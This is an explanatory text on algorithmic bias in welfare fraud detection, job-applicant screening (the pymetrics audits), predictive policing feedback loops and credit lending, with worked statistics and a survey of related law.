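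The city's executive still saw a role for algorithms after the pilot. In its October 2023 reply to the city's auditors, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), it called a ban undesirable and unnecessary. It argued that well-designed algorithms can be more objective than caseworkers, and that human bias is at least as hard to detect. The reply covered the city's algorithms in general and came about six weeks before Groot Wassink ended the Smart Check project.

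Critics objected to the project before anyone knew the pilot's results. The Participation Council, an advisory group that included people on benefits, persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and leave out age, but it still wanted the experiment stopped. In March 2022 it wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone through the algorithm was disproportionate. This objection would have applied even if the model had equal error rates across groups. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the elected city council, said councillors learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin, after years of work. By then, the city had developed a detailed procedure for testing the model without holding a political debate about whether to profile applicants.

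In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) makes this argument more generally. Even if COMPAS had made the same errors for black and white defendants, we would still have to ask whether the state should detain people for crimes they might commit. Researchers who concentrate on differences between groups can overlook what the state owes everyone, including an explanation and a chance to appeal. Narayanan notes that welfare-fraud systems have often lacked these protections.

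Narayanan thinks bias audits have become a ritual, and that vendors of hiring software have used them for publicity while avoiding independent tests of whether their products work. He calls a fairness correction "a bandage for a bandage" when an institution is using the algorithm to avoid fixing a deeper problem. But he acknowledges it is hard to tell whether such corrections delay deeper reform or merely fail to help. Amsterdam did test whether its model worked, as well as whether it was biased, and the model failed both tests.

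Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (June 2026) called for governments to prohibit risk profiling in law enforcement, migration and social security. Amnesty defines risk profiling as estimating how likely people are to break a law or rule. It argues that these systems single people out for resembling past offenders rather than for anything they have done. It says more data would not fix this, because the records reflect past inequality and officials build their own priorities into the choice of what to predict. The organisation also wants public bodies to stop using such systems now, without waiting for a ban (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*).

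Other critics would allow some uses of algorithms in welfare. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews government systems, would permit profiling welfare recipients under strict conditions and without using protected characteristics. De Zwart suggested that Amsterdam could instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied.

A ban on algorithms would still leave caseworkers deciding whom to investigate. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that the city had gone back to a process its own analysis had found biased. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

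## Hiring models that passed a pooled audit and failed job by job

Amsterdam had one model to test, but a hiring software company may have hundreds in use at once, and their results can look fair on average even if many of the models are not. pymetrics, a startup that screened job applicants with online games, said it removed bias from every model before an employer used it. When its researchers combined the results for all the jobs it screened, they found no racial gap large enough to concern American regulators. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) tested the jobs separately in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. Black applicants were at a disadvantage, by the regulators' standard, in about one in ten of the jobs with enough data.

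### How pymetrics built and checked a model

Applicants played 12 or 16 short games that measured traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. Nobody won or lost, and the software recorded how each person played. To build a model for a job, pymetrics asked the employer to choose employees who did that job well, usually 50 to 100, and had them play the same games. It then trained a model to distinguish these employees from a sample of other players in its database. Applicants who played like the chosen employees got high scores, and pymetrics recommended them to the employer.

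The models did not use race or sex as inputs, but groups played the games differently. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues examined 64 gameplay features in one client's data. Men and women differed significantly on 19 or 30 of them, depending on the statistical test. If an employer's best performers were mostly men, a model could therefore learn to favour styles of play more common among men.

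To prevent this, pymetrics tested each model on a "bias group" of more than 10,000 past players who had stated their sex and race, with equal numbers from each demographic group. The software searched for a set of game features that predicted well with as little bias as possible. The company's policy was to release a model only if every demographic group's pass rate in this test was at least 80% of the highest group's. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) told customers that "we proactively debias each of our algorithms" to comply with federal rules.

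Wilson and colleagues audited this process in the summer of 2020. pymetrics paid for the audit before seeing the findings, through a grant to the auditors' university. The auditors examined the code behind seven completed models, five of which pymetrics had picked at random, but had the full data for only one. They tried to get a biased model past the checks by feeding in manipulated data about employees, and failed. They concluded that pymetrics did what it said it did.

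The audit did not cover what happened after release. pymetrics said it rechecked its models every year on real applicants and replaced any that failed, but its agreement with the auditors excluded those checks. The auditors also couldn't establish whether the bias group resembled the people who would apply for a particular job. Engler (2021), in *We're using AI more and more for hiring*, looked at early audits of hiring software and argued that auditing alone would not make vendors accountable.

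### The four-fifths rule

The 80% threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) adopted in 1978. To apply it, an auditor calculates an impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

A ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, suggests adverse impact. Small numbers of applicants can produce a low ratio by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues also required the gap to be statistically significant:

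z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates of the most selected group and the group in question, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for the two groups combined. If z is at least 1.96, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

Suppose a model recommends 30 of 50 white applicants (60%) and 18 of 40 black applicants (45%). The impact ratio is 0.75, but z is only 1.4, so the difference doesn't count as adverse impact. With the same rates and ten times as many applicants, z is 4.5 and the difference does count as adverse impact.

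Across all the jobs pymetrics screened for, its models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of black applicants. The impact ratio is 52.5 / 58.3, or 0.90, which passes. The models recommended 53.3% of Asian applicants and 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, and the impact ratios for both groups also pass.

### Testing each job separately

The guidelines are meant to detect discrimination by a single employer in filling a particular job. Bommasani and colleagues therefore argue that an audit of a vendor should test each position separately. pymetrics gave them records of about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, made between December 2018 and December 2022. The company could ask them to remove confidential information but could not veto the research.

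They tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race. With hundreds of tests, some positions would seem to fail by chance, so they applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%.

| Group | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one of them | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
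|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 30.7% | 25.9% |
| Asian | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 18.5% | 14.7% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| White | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 1.1% | 0.8% |

The three percentages in each row are shares of positions, applications and applicants. The positions with adverse impact against black applicants were about a tenth of those tested, but they received a quarter of black applicants' applications. The share of applicants is higher still because some people applied to several positions, only one of which had adverse impact. Stanford HAI's summary of the study, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives 26% as the share of black applicants, but that is the share of their applications.

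Without the correction for multiple tests, 136 positions (17.6%) failed the audit for black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues note that this figure may also matter to regulators, who can choose to investigate a single suspicious employer.

Women and men got similar results in nearly every position, but 43.8% of applications from black women went to positions with adverse impact on black women. Part of this difference is probably arithmetic, because dividing applicants by both race and sex creates more groups. With more groups, the highest selection rate tends to be higher, and the other groups' rates are more likely to fall below four-fifths of it.

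Only about 40% of applicants stated their race, so the researchers had to leave out positions with too few answers, and they expect that they undercounted adverse impact as a result. The ratio for a particular position could also be too high or too low if the people who answered differed from those who didn't. The study applied an American rule to applicants worldwide, of whom 16% gave the United States as their country and more than half gave no country.

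### How pooling hides a gap

Stanford HAI explains the effect of pooling using the example of a tool that often recommends black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for the less selected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 350 of 500 (70%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 0.71 |
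| Finance | 175 of 500 (35%) | 275 of 500 (55%) | 0.64 |
| Both jobs pooled | 525 of 1,000 (52.5%) | 525 of 1,000 (52.5%) | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, one for white applicants and the other for black applicants, but the pooled figures show perfect equality.

Opposite failures like these can't explain much of the pymetrics result, because only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants. But pooling can also hide a gap that always runs in the same direction. Suppose the warehouse model recommends 80% of white and 60% of black applicants, and the finance model recommends 40% and 30%. Black applicants do worse, with an impact ratio of 0.75 in both jobs. If 800 of 1,000 black applicants apply to the warehouse, but only 300 of 1,000 white applicants do, the pooled rates are 54% for black applicants and 52% for white ones. Black applicants seem slightly ahead because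 more of them applied for the job that was easier to get.

Something similar seems to have happened in the pymetrics data. Bommasani and colleagues calculate that black applicants would have received 11,513 more recommendations if the models for the 82 failing positions had recommended them at the same rate as the most selected group. That would have raised their pooled selection rate from 52.5% to about 60%, above the rate for white applicants. The pooled figure must therefore reflect where people applied, or small advantages for black applicants in other positions, as well as how the models treated applicants for the same job.

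Grouping positions by occupation also hid most of the problem. Only one group, architecture and engineering, had average impact ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

### Why a model that passed its test could fail in use

pymetrics had an unusually precise aim, because it promised that each model would meet a numerical standard. Some models didn't meet that standard with real applicants, which is a bias-intent mismatch. Whether they also amplified bias is unknown, because the study has no suitable baseline, such as how the same employers chose applicants before they used the games.

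The study doesn't establish why the models failed. One plausible reason is that a job's applicants differed from the bias group. Suppose a model favours quick reactions and passes 60% of younger players and 30% of older ones, whatever their race. In the bias group, half of the black players and half of the white players are young, so the model passes 45% of each. At one employer, 80% of white applicants are young but only 40% of black applicants are. The model passes 54% of these white applicants and 42% of the black ones, an impact ratio of 0.78.

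The way pymetrics chose its models may also have made the test results look slightly too good. Its software compared many sets of features on the bias group and kept one that did well there, and some of that success could have been luck. With more than 10,000 people in the group, this effect was probably small. Employers could ask for changes to the fairness testing, and the audit's conclusions don't apply to models whose testing was changed.

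The choice of cut-off may also explain the different results, because a model's impact ratio can change with the score needed to pass. pymetrics tested its models at the 50th and 70th percentiles. Bommasani and colleagues counted every score above 0.5 as a recommendation, as pymetrics had advised. Some employers instead divided applicants into three or five tiers, so the measured ratios may not reflect their decisions.

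pymetrics may have caught some of the failures itself. If its yearly check led it to replace a biased model, the applications that the old model had scored would still be in the data. Neither study examined how well those checks worked.

Adverse impact is enough to start an investigation in the United States, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. An employer can defend a test that the job requires, and the researchers had no independent evidence of how well the games predicted job performance. They also couldn't tell whether pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory model that worked as well. The data end in 2022, the year another company bought pymetrics. The findings may not apply to other screening methods, such as language models that read résumés.

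### Rejected by every employer

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many employers use the same or similar algorithms. pymetrics let applicants play its games only once every 330 days, and reused their results for any other job they applied for in that time. Forty-two of its models also served more than one employer. Someone whose style of play suited few models could therefore be rejected by one company after another.

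Bommasani and colleagues call it systemic rejection when an applicant gets no recommendation for any of the positions they apply to. Some people will be this unlucky even if employers decide independently, so the researchers compared the actual rate with a baseline:

chance of rejection everywhere = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

Each s is the selection rate at one of the k positions. pymetrics rejected 41.8% of applicants on average. If rejections were independent at that rate, 3% of people who applied to four positions and about 0.02% of people who applied to ten would be rejected from all of them. The actual figures were 10% and 4%. The researchers' baseline differs somewhat from these estimates because it used the selection rates of the positions people actually applied to. The actual rate of systemic rejection was higher than that baseline for every number of applications.

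The 4% figure describes very few people. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so about 20 of them were turned down by all ten. More than 84% of applicants applied to just one position.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), who had sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies. Some of those companies used screening algorithms, but probably not all from the same vendor. Among fictional applicants who applied for ten jobs, 3.2% heard back from none of them, compared with the 6.4% expected if the companies' decisions were independent. Across all numbers of applications, the results did not differ significantly from this baseline. They took this to suggest that the excess rejections at pymetrics may be distinctive of screening by a single vendor.

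The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Even if every employer uses its own method, a good candidate will tend to impress more of them than a poor one. Some of the excess at pymetrics could therefore reflect real differences between people, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no separate measure of applicants' quality. The chance of ten rejections was also about the same in both datasets, but it was surprising only at pymetrics, where more than half of applications succeeded, compared with roughly a quarter in the experiment.

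In a simulation, pymetrics ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant got recommendations from at least 52. Because nobody applies for every job, the researchers then limited each person to models that shared at least one applicant with a model that had actually assessed that person. Under this limit, applicants needed 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected by every model below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent. A recommendation only gets an application in front of a recruiter.

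### Does a shared algorithm leave more people without jobs?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that monoculture need not exclude more people from work. Suppose two firms have one job each, and both use an algorithm that ranks three candidates in the order A, B, C. The first firm hires A, the second hires B, and C gets no job. If the second firm used a different algorithm that ranked them C, B, A, the firms would hire A and C, and B would get no job despite coming second on both lists. One person is jobless in either case because there are only two jobs.

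The same reasoning applies to groups. A candidate can miss out without being last on any list, as B's case shows, so using many different algorithms may not protect a minority, even if they are unlikely all to rank its members last. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that the risk depends on the algorithms. If every algorithm that firms might adopt would rank one group or another at the bottom, variety gives every group a better chance. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one can't shut out a whole group, but a mixture could still do so by accident.

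Hedden and Raghavan's argument concerns who ends up with a job, while the pymetrics data show who passed the first screening. Kathleen Creel, who worked on the pymetrics study, has argued elsewhere that only applicants who get human consideration have had a chance at the job. Hedden and Raghavan compare this to saying that a team that misses the playoffs never had a chance at the championship. In their view, passing a screening is usually worth little to someone who doesn't get the job.

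Hedden and Raghavan are less convincing on whether people can improve their prospects. One objection to monoculture is that an applicant can't learn from a rejection if one firm passes the same score on to the next. They reply that this caricatures the algorithm as considering only things people can't change. But pymetrics reused people's game results for up to 330 days, so an applicant who had played badly could do little about it for most of a year.

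Hedden and Raghavan think a stronger objection is that a shared algorithm repeats its mistakes everywhere. With many independent algorithms, a good candidate overlooked by one firm may impress another. In a model they discuss, the chance that only the best candidates get jobs approaches 100% as the number of firms with independent, equally accurate algorithms increases. Firms could get much of this benefit from a shared algorithm that averaged many different ones, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether that is practical.

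They also point out that monoculture may make discrimination easier to find and fix. The pymetrics study supports this, because a single vendor's records let the researchers compare 156 employers. The reply doesn't affect the findings of adverse impact, which concern how each model treated applicants for the same job.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers to get a bias audit before using an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates, as Fisher Phillips' *Happy Early New Year* (2022) explains. The law took effect in January 2023, but the city didn't issue its final rules until that April and planned to begin enforcement on 5 July, according to Mobley and Flanagan's *New York City set to enforce AI law* (2023).

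The city lets a vendor give an auditor data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues say the city's worked example appears to combine all of the data. An audit of pymetrics that combined data this way would find an impact ratio of 0.90 for black applicants and miss all 82 failing positions. The researchers recommend that auditors and regulators calculate the ratio for each position.

In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit that judged New York City's enforcement of its law on AI hiring tools "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city's review had found one. The city agency responsible agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations,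 according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

### Federal enforcement

The four-fifths rule is a way to detect disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. In 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which challenged holding employers and others liable for disparate impact. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the Uniform Guidelines were unlawful and unconstitutional because they encouraged employers to take race into account. OPM, which manages the federal workforce, then removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. The change took effect on 31 July and has limited practical impact on private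 employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

The EEOC has moved more slowly. It listed the guidelines for repeal in its July agenda, which National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes as a statement of intent, not a change in the law. By October it had sent the proposed repeal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. On 24 June, a White House office had already renewed approval of the guidelines' record-keeping requirements until June 2029. DirectEmployers (2026) advised federal contractors to keep asking applicants for their race and sex.

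The Civil Rights Act of 1964 would still apply if the guidelines were repealed, because only Congress can amend it. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Act's disparate-impact provisions still protect workers whom AI screens out unfairly. The test for any screening method, Burrows says, is still whether it measures what the job requires.

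Evidence of disparate impact may become harder to get. In December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to file annual reports on the race and sex of their workers, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, says the agency can still subpoena such data when it investigates an employer. The reports covered employees, not applicants, so they could not have shown what happened at pymetrics. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain hiring vendors' records, and that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access. pymetrics shared its data voluntarily, and the researchers worry that their findings will discourage other companies from doing the same.

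## Predictive policing and data gathered where the model points

Predictive policing software helps create the data it learns from, whereas the models in the earlier cases were trained on data that already existed. The software uses records of past crimes to predict where more will happen, police send patrols there, and the officers record the crimes they find. The places with the most patrols gain the most new records, which shape the next predictions. A district can keep looking more dangerous than its neighbours because police spend more time there. In mathematical models, this feedback loop can preserve an early error indefinitely, or turn a small difference in crime into a very large difference in policing. Field studies have measured arrests and predictions but could not observe the loop itself.

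### Drug crime in Oakland

Nobody has a complete list of the crimes committed in a city, so it is hard to tell how far police records differ from actual crime. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) addressed this problem by studying drug crime in Oakland, California, since health surveys ask people about drug use without involving the police. They combined the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a synthetic population, an artificial set of residents that matches the city's demographics, to estimate how many drug users lived in each small square of a map.

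By this estimate, drug use was fairly even across the city. But in the police records for 2010, West Oakland and the neighbourhoods around International Boulevard, two largely non-white, low-income areas, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest American vendors, on the police records. It adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks:

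predicted rate = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is a square's background rate of recorded crime, t is the current time, and each tᵢ is the time of an earlier recorded crime in that square. θ is the average number of further crimes that each recorded crime sets off, and ω controls how quickly the effect fades. The formula leaves out race and income, but also unrecorded crimes.

For each day of 2011, the researchers recorded which squares the algorithm would have selected for police to target. It would have targeted black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use was about the same in every group. The American Mathematical Society puts it at just over 15% for white people, slightly higher than for the others.

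That result involved no feedback loop, because the researchers had assumed that extra patrols would find no extra crime. In a second simulation, they added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police, and fed the new records back into it. The algorithm's predictions increasingly placed most crime in the squares it had already targeted. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation doesn't show how strong the effect would have been in Oakland.

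PredPol's defenders objected that the company did not predict drug crime. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, that drugs were the crime for which an independent estimate existed. Another objection was that people don't always take drugs at home. Lum answered that most drug use happens indoors, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession rather than dealing. The estimate could still be wrong about particular streets, but the second simulation doesn't depend on it. Even records that began as a fair sample would become less representative if police kept finding extra crime where the algorithm sent them.

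### Red and black balls

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out what the loop does in the long run. They imagined one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day goes as follows:

1. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back. The officer patrols A if it is red and B if it is black.
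2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to that district's true crime rate.
3. If the officer finds one, a new ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

The assumptions are generous to the police. The officer is equally observant everywhere and records only real crimes.

Suppose the two districts have the same amount of crime, but the records start at 60 for A and 40 for B. The next recorded crime has a 60% chance of being in A, which would make A's share 61/101, and a 40% chance of being in B, which would make it 60/101. The average is:

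0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 0.6

The expected share is still 60%, and the same calculation applies after every later record. The correct share, given the true crime rates, is 50%. On average, the loop therefore preserves the 10-point error in the original data without amplifying it, however long the process runs.

In any single run, A's share wanders at first and then settles. Ensign and colleagues cite a proof that the final share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting numbers of balls. If the urn starts with 60 and 40, A's final share will usually be between about 50% and 69%. If it starts with 6 and 4, the range is about 30% to 86%. When there are few records at the start, a few chance discoveries can permanently affect how police divide their time.

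If the true crime rates differ, the district with more crime eventually accounts for almost all the records. Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, and the records start out equal. B should get 11/21, or 52.4%, of the patrols. At first, 52.4% of new records come from B. But once B gets 52.4% of the patrols, 54.8% of new records come from B, because it now has both more crime and more visits. B's share of new records is always higher than its share of the old ones, so its overall share keeps rising towards 100%.

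The drift can be very slow. If each district starts with 50 records, it would take about 7,000 more records for the difference in crime rates alone to raise B's share to 60%. The drift is faster if old records expire, because each new record then counts for more. PredPol's predictions also give less weight to older crimes.

Sending every patrol to the top-ranked district locks in the error much sooner. If A starts with 60 records and B with 40, the officer goes to A every day. Once the officer has found another 100 crimes, A has 160 of the 200 records, or 80%. Even if B had twice as much crime as A, the records would never show it. Ensign and colleagues did not test this rule, though they describe PredPol as sending officers each day to the areas with the highest predictions.

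### Discounting crimes where patrols are common

Their correction is to discard some of the crimes that officers find. If patrols go to A 90% of the time, the police should drop 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. In the urn, this means drawing a second ball and adding the new one only if the second ball is the other colour. If s is the share of patrols that go to A, then:

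chance of adding a record for A = s × (A's crime rate) × (1 − s)

chance of adding a record for B = (1 − s) × (B's crime rate) × s

Both lines contain s × (1 − s), so the new records are proportional to the true crime rates however patrols are currently split. In the 60/40 example with a crime rate of 10% in both areas, 1,000 visits would find 60 crimes in A and 40 in B. The police would keep 40% of the records from A and 60% of those from B, which is 24 from each.

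The correction works only if the police send at least some patrols to both districts. If they always patrol only the top-ranked district, A, then s is 1, and they discard everything they find in A and find nothing in B, so the records never change.

Police also learn about crimes from residents, who can call from a district without a patrol. Accurate reports from residents weaken the loop. Giving these reports any weight will eventually bring the records back to 50/50 if crime rates are equal, but an error remains if they are not. Ensign and colleagues tested this using Lum and Isaac's estimates of daily drug use in three Oakland districts. The table gives the share for the district with the most past records. The last column comes from their formula, with officers' discoveries and residents' reports weighted equally.

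| Compared with | Share of past records | Correct share of patrols | Long-run share, discoveries only | Long-run share, with reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District with the second-most records | 62% | 56.7% | 100% | about 60% |
| Randomly chosen district | 99% | 61.0% | 100% | about 66% |

To correct the mixed records, the police would discount their own discoveries as before, but count residents' reports from the unvisited district at full weight. In simulations, this brought the urn's long-run share close to the correct one. The researchers also ran PredPol's algorithm for a simulated year, 300 times, training it each day on the previous 180 days. Its predictions varied widely between runs and did not settle on the correct split. When the records were filtered, the predictions stayed around that split but were still noisy.

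The correction assumes that residents' reports match the true crime rate. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, gives reasons to doubt this. One American survey study found that victims reported only 40% of nonlethal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes, and that non-white victims were less likely to report them. Another study, of 26 large cities, found that people reported more household thefts when a city had more police officers. Residents' reports can therefore be part of the feedback loop too. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their correction might not work if reporting is skewed.

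They also assume that a district with 60% of the crime should get 60% of the police. Someone who thinks patrols do little good, or that minor drug offences don't justify them, could reject that target even if the software measured crime perfectly.

### Arrests in Los Angeles

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, say that in practice place-based systems mostly use crimes that the public reports, such as burglary. They argue that any feedback loop would therefore lead police towards places where people are asking for help. To see whether the software changed whom police arrested, they analysed a randomised trial run in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013.

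Each day, officers got a map of 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. The boxes came from either the algorithm or a police analyst, chosen at random, and the officers did not know which. The algorithm predicted burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

Counting only black, Latino and white people, black people made up 41% of those arrested on both software days and comparison days. The Latino and white shares also barely changed, and total arrests were about the same. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on software days, but the software's boxes also contained far more reported crime. The North Hollywood figures in the table adjust for its smaller number of software days.

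| Division | Arrests, analyst's boxes | Arrests, software's boxes | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, analyst | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Randomisation makes this good evidence that switching from analysts to software did not cause a large, immediate change in the racial mix of arrests. It is weaker evidence about small changes, because only about 6% of the arrests on software days happened inside the boxes. Even if all of those had been of black people, the black share of all arrests would have risen by less than three percentage points. Inside the boxes, arrests of black people rose from 82 to 182, and their share rose from 49% to 56%. With so few arrests, the change in racial mix was not statistically distinguishable from chance.

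The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. Software and analysts alternated at random by day within the same division, so a crime recorded on either kind of day could influence the maps for both. A bias that built up over time could have affected both sides of the comparison. If analysts already sent police to the wrong places, software that did the same would have appeared harmless.

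Brantingham and colleagues say that the study can't show whether arrests were biased to begin with and didn't cover stops and searches that ended without an arrest. They are pessimistic about systems that use arrests or crimes where officers have a lot of discretion. Brantingham and Mohler also had a stake in the result. According to Isaac, they turned their research into the company PredPol in January 2012, during the trial.

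### PredPol's predictions in 38 places

PredPol said that leaving out race data "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" seen with other systems. The Markup, an American news organisation that investigates technology, tested the company's assurances with Gizmodo after finding PredPol's predictions on an unsecured server. They analysed 5.9 million predictions for 38 cities and counties, made between February 2018 and January 2021. More than one in 33 Americans lived where the software could have influenced patrols, according to The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021).

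The reporters matched the predictions to census block groups, which usually contain 600 to 3,000 people. In 84% of the places, black or Latino residents made up a larger share of the most-targeted block groups than of the whole jurisdiction. In 74%, white residents made up a larger share of the least-targeted ones. But the typical correlation between the number of predictions and the black share of a block group was only 0.16, and ten places did not follow the pattern. In some of those, the software had targeted car parks and main roads in wealthier white areas.

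Block groups are much larger than PredPol's boxes, which could have distorted the results. The reporters therefore looked at individual blocks in places whose population had changed little since the 2010 census. In about two-thirds of these block groups, the most-targeted block had a higher share of black or Latino residents than the typical block around it.

Brian MacDonald, the company's chief executive, said the software had no information about who lived in an area. He said some areas got more predictions because their residents reported more crime. The Markup could not rule this out, because it had no independent measure of crime. Its analysis showed that the predictions were unequal, but not that they were more unequal than crime itself. Still, omitting race does not guarantee equal treatment. The hospital cost score also left out race and still disadvantaged black patients.

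MacDonald's explanation does not cover every use of the software. PredPol told its customers not to predict crimes such as drug offences, where officers choose whom to pursue, but The Markup found that some customers predicted them anyway. In Piscataway, New Jersey, the software made nearly 9,600 predictions of drug-related crime, and police there arrested black people for cannabis possession at twice the rate of white people.

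A 2018 study led by one of the company's founders had already estimated that the software would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents. The researchers found a way to reduce the disparity, but it made the predictions somewhat less accurate. MacDonald told The Markup that the company had not adopted it because it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

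To detect a feedback loop, The Markup needed data on where officers went and what they recorded there. Almost every police department refused to share it. Plainfield, New Jersey, was one of two that shared any, and its officers had responded to less than 2% of the predictions, though the records may have been incomplete. Data from 11 departments showed no strong link between predictions and arrests. If officers mostly ignored the software, it could hardly have changed the records it learned from.

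### Loans that nobody made

Lending can create the model loop described in the first section, because a lender learns whether applicants repay only if it approves their loans. If a model wrongly rates people from one neighbourhood as risky and the lender rejects them, the lender can't collect the repayment data that would reveal the error.

Scarone (2026), in *Principled Bias Detection and Mitigation across the ML Data Lifecycle*, simulated ten rounds of lending. In each round, a model approved the applicants it predicted would repay, then learned from the outcomes of their loans. Scarone compared several ways of handling the rejected applicants and tracked the share of defaulters in the training data. In one dataset, 22% of the population defaulted. When the model learned only from approved applicants, the share in its training data fell to 17.1%. When it also learned from rejected applicants,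 labelled with its own predictions, the share rose to 26.8%.

The method that used the model's own guesses had the highest accuracy and recall (the share of positive cases a model finds) in all six set-ups, although it distorted the data badly. An ideal lender that saw every applicant's true outcome was less accurate than one that learned only from approved applicants. Scarone attributes this to real outcomes being more varied and therefore harder to predict. A lender that chose its method by accuracy would pick the worst one and believe its model was improving.

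Scarone suggests that lenders approve a small share of the applicants they would normally reject and see whether they repay. In a simulation, approving 2% to 5% of these applicants was enough to reveal how distorted the data had become, with almost no loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell by only 1.5% when the simulated lender approved all the applicants it would normally reject. Police could do the equivalent by sending some patrols to places the software ranks low. The simulation measured how far the training data departed from the population of applicants, not differences between racial groups or between men and women. The distortion would widen such differences only if the model's mistaken rejections fell more heavily on one group.

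A credit score can also help cause the default it predicts, for example by making loans more expensive. Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, studied this using a 14-day cut-off that affects how many credit inquiries count against a person's score. One more counted inquiry lowered scores by an average of five points. It had no effect on default among people with clean records, but raised default by 3.2 percentage points over two years among people with past credit problems. For this group, at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default was self-fulfilling.

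Duarte and Fonseca show that a scoring company aiming for accurate forecasts would want to limit the defaults that its low scores cause. A company aiming only to separate defaulters from everyone else would have no reason to limit them, because each one makes its scores look better at telling the two groups apart.

### Predictive policing and the law since 2021

When The Markup investigated PredPol, 11 of the 13 American police departments that replied to its questions said they no longer used the software. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023.

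Other forces continued to use similar methods. Amnesty International reported in February 2025 that almost three-quarters of British police forces had used some form of predictive policing, mostly to predict where crime would happen. That August, the British government announced plans for an AI crime map of England and Wales by 2030. Amnesty's June 2026 call for a ban on risk profiling, mentioned in the discussion of Amsterdam, also covered law enforcement.

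Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban does not cover predictions about places.

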